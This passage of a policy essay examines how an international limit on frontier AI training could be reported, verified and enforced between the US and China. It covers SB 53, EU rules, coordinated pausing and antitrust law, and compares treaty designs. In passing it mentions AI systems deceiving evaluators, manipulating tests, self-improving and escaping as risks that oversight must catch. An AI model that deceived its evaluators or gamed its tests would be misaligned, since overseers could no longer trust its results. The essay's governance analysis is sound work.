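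These laws also require some things that companies used to do voluntarily. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

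None of these laws limits the size of a training run. The run in the example hurt nobody, so the company would probably not have to report it as an incident in California. The state could act if the company had included the limit in its published safety framework, because the company would then have broken its own rule. Lawmakers could therefore connect an international limit to existing law fairly simply by requiring every company to include the limit in its framework. The fine would have to be much larger, because $1 million is very little compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

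The European Commission might hear about the training run before the US government does. A company that intends to offer a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. California's emergency services office, which receives the reports under SB 53, may pass them to the federal government but does not have to.

Congress could also replace the state rules. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state laws on AI models for three years. Developers would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and submit to audits by independent organisations overseen by the Commerce Department. The federal government would then know more about the companies, but only if the auditors had to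 report their findings to it. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would set up a testing framework but leave incident reporting voluntary (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The government might struggle to check the evaluator's report. Lee and Hedlin write that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. If CAISSI spent its whole budget on testing 59 models a year, it would have about $250,000 for each. The Trump administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report breaches and other incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to use them.

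### From Washington to Beijing

Once American officials had confirmed the violation, they would have to decide what they could legally tell China. Federal law punishes officials who disclose trade secrets without authority, and export controls might cover some details of how the company trained its model. Congress could solve this by specifying what a notice to China may contain. The company's name, the date and the total FLOP would probably be enough for China to ask for an inspection, and would reveal little about the company's methods.

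A violation by a Chinese company would raise different problems. Beijing has broad authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as split among that regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies, with no specialised centre like CAISSI. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or its records.

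China's binding rules also depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). The rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they don't give independent evaluators a right to stay inside a company while it trains a model. They might not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, though such models matter most for a limit on automated research. A newer Chinese safety framework mentions models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance.

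Lee and Hedlin want China to divide the work more clearly, with the internet regulator setting the reporting rules and technical bodies designing the tests. Both governments need these reforms for their own purposes, so neither has to wait for the other.

### Would one state believe the other's evaluators?

Trump adviser David Sacks said that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). China could say the same about evaluators invited by American companies. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, supports embedded evaluators but agrees that they solve this problem only inside the company, not between rival states.

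The objection is weaker for some reports than for others. If Washington told Beijing that an American company had broken the limit, Beijing would have good reason to believe it, because the United States would gain little by making it up. Most reports, however, would say that every American company had complied, and those would be much less convincing.

The IAEA tests each country's own accounts of its nuclear material. AI inspection could work similarly. Evaluators and national regulators could examine every large training run, and the rival state could then repeat a random sample on equipment it trusts, such as the sealed computers in Cankaya's design. China would not have to trust METR or get the same access, and the United States would not have to open every file to Chinese inspectors.

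Both states would still have to agree that the equipment worked. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found commercial technology for 15 of them. But that technology is dependable only if whoever runs the model cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state. Ansari notes that states can jointly establish certification authorities that no single jurisdiction can build. If companies regulate themselves without such an authority, they can show a rival government a meter reading, but that government has to trust them that the meter is accurate.

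Money-laundering controls show that rival states can combine company reporting with international review. Banks report suspicious payments to an agency in their own country, which can exchange information with similar agencies abroad. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members include the United States and China, reviews how well each member's system works and publicly lists countries with serious failings. But a bank's report usually concerns a suspected criminal, whereas a report about AI might embarrass one of the country's most valuable companies, so governments would be more tempted to suppress it.

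### When may competitors slow down together?

An evaluator's finding also matters to the company's competitors, who may be about to train a similar model. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a procedure for this in 2023:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also holds back similar models and related publications.
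3. The other developers learn about the failure and do the same with their similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, with outsiders overseeing the investigation.
5. Developers resume work when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave open the two hardest definitions, which are how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. A low threshold would stop work too often, while a high one could let a dangerous model through.

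They describe four versions of the procedure, which American antitrust law would treat very differently. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, assesses that risk:

| Version | Who checks that developers stop | Who decides when they resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low, because nobody has made an agreement |
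| Pausing agreement | The other developers, who can impose contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor hired by every developer | The auditor | Easier to defend, but still uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Mostly gone, because the developers are obeying a law |

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. They treat some agreements as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall in this second group, and a joint pause is formally an agreement to stop making better products.

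Even a court that applied the rule of reason might not accept safety as a justification. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that. A company that lost might have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

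Companies are more likely to trust an agreement to pause if it has firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, but these features also make the legal problem worse because they are good evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, considers agreements that prevent a catastrophe lawful and good for competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks companies have made things harder for themselves by talking about a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated later releases as a consequence.

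Much of the disagreement goes away if sharing safety information is treated separately from agreeing to slow down. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, says the company has worked with Anthropic and Google on safety without needing an antitrust waiver. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law, and AI companies could probably warn each other about an escaping agent on the same basis. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

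Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they intend to challenge a plan. The department's acting antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has invited AI companies to bring their concerns to him. But these reviews often take months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent safety work, and a favourable answer would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says an existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

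### What would an exemption do?

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks in July 2026, would let companies agree to delay training, testing, release or other AI work, but only to reduce serious security risks. The bill defines these risks to include loss of control and some forms of self-improving AI. Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

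The companies would not need the department's approval, but if somebody sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a slowdown that seemed likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

One clause would hinder an international agreement. It would let the Justice Department use the notices only to decide whether to seek a court order, and would require the department to keep them secret from the public. If officials learned from the notices that every leading American company had agreed to slow down, they would have no right to tell China through the incident channel. Congress could fix this by letting the companies consent to wider use of their notices.

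Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026). Even if Congress passed one, it would not bind foreign authorities. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreeing to do no more than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard would have to leave each other free to exceed it.

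### Who would write the rules?

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He fears that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules.

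Both men have a point, which is similar to Karpf's about checkpoints that only rich companies can pass. A government could reduce the danger by setting the limit itself and letting companies decide only how to meet it. It could also choose the auditors, as Lee and Hedlin propose. Felstead prefers a law that tells developers when to stop, which would remove the need for a broad exemption and take that decision away from the companies.

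A regulator with little expertise may copy the industry's standards, as the Interior Department did with offshore drilling. A larger budget for CAISSI might therefore do more than a stricter legal text to stop companies from writing rules to suit themselves.

Another option is a hybrid model like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA. Most brokers have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and must approve most of its rules. An AI version could draw on the companies' expertise and give it legal force, but only if the overseeing agency was willing to reject bad rules.

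Alaga and Schuett think the version with a mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. They expected developers to resist giving one organisation so much power, and in 2023 they could name only one suitable candidate, ARC Evals. That group has since become METR, which now has evaluators at Anthropic and an assessment under way at OpenAI. The two companies have already hired the same assessor, but to make METR their mutual auditor they would still have to let it pass warnings between them and agree to stop when it told them to.

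If each developer chose a different auditor, companies would find it easier to join but harder to agree on what counted as a failure. Some might also try to trigger a pause so they could catch up.

### Four ways to connect companies and states

Proposals for an international agreement differ in how much they rely on oversight inside companies. Belfield's proposal builds on national licensing, while Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty. Gan summarises and tests Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Wagman proposes shared warning signs with agreed brakes.

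| Design | Who inspects | What it limits | What triggers action | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National regulators and auditors; an International AI Agency monitors their work | Frontier training runs, initially above 10²⁶ FLOP | A planned run above the threshold, or a failed safety test | The run stops; the company may lose access to chips, and its country may lose chip imports |
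| Scher and colleagues | An international technical body; the United States and China also check for themselves | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |
| Plan A | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres | Frontier development between 2035 and 2040 | AI reaches the level of top human experts | In Gan's model, the other country may start developing again |
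| Wagman | Embedded evaluators, plus ways for states to detect cheating | Particular development steps | Agreed signs that danger is outpacing safeguards | Costs high enough to make cheating unattractive |

Belfield's proposal makes the most use of domestic oversight. At first, companies would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, they would have to submit a detailed argument that the run was safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might need permission to begin. The International AI Agency would monitor whether each country's regulator met a common standard, and would try out its own data-centre inspections only at a late stage.

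That arrangement would be relatively easy to start, because it lets countries inspect their own companies. But an agency that mostly examines national regulators could miss a violation that a regulator chose to overlook. A certificate would also be worth little if the regulator behind it could not test the models, and CAISSI's present budget might not be enough for such testing.

Scher and colleagues' proposal relies less on companies' goodwill or on national regulators. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. If both original members had to agree, either could block a decision against itself, so it is sensible that the draft lets each country gather its own evidence and decide whether it is satisfied.

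Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and a five-year pause would begin six years later. During the pause, companies could train models only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent. The pause is much longer than any that Gan's examples could support, so Plan A would need cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or limits on the growth of compute.

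Wagman argues that governments should agree in advance on warning signs, and on which work would slow or stop if they appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her examples of warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, better attempts to manipulate tests, unusual increases in chip use, and practices that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. She expects the two governments to agree more easily about catastrophes than about privacy, censorship or military uses.

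This would tie a slowdown more closely to the danger than a limit on FLOP does, but the signs would be much harder to measure. Suppose a company had to slow down once AI research was advancing at twice its earlier speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from below that threshold to above it. Two governments could cite the same report, one to argue that the company had to slow down and the other to argue that it had not yet reached the threshold.

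A compute limit is easier for outsiders to check, but it only roughly tracks danger. Evaluators inside a company can look for the danger itself, though a rival state has more reason to doubt their reports. The two states could combine these approaches by treating a breach of the compute limit as a violation that either could investigate, and by requiring a company's government to call the other side within a few days of a warning sign. A warning sign would then lead to questions and inspections before accusations.

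### What about countries and models outside the agreement?

A country that stays out of the agreement could keep developing AI while the members slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused together without binding anyone else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The estimate is rough, but it suggests that outsiders threaten a long pause more than a short slowdown. Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two, which the United States and China might manage alone. A pause of five years or more would need most other countries with advanced chips to join. Scher and colleagues propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions if that fails. Belfield's restrictions on chip exports could also persuade them, as long as the countries that make the best chips cooperated.

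Models with public weights raise a different difficulty because nobody can take them back. Alaga and Schuett want developers to withdraw access to models similar to one that has failed a test, so they ask participants not to release frontier models openly. They accept that open release of less powerful models is often valuable. Ansari notes that users who have the weights can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

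States could still require a check before release. Lee and Hedlin point to a framework that the Chinese company Z.ai is developing with Concordia, an AI safety organisation. Developers could release a "green" model in full. They would release a "yellow" model in stages or restrict access to it while they assessed the risks, and hold back a "red" model until a review was complete. A Chinese framework matters because Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models. But a regulator would have to make the framework binding, and someone other than the developer would have to choose each model's colour.

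No such check could recall models already public. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models. People can also get better results from an existing model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. An agreement that limited only training would not cover the extra computation used to run the model.
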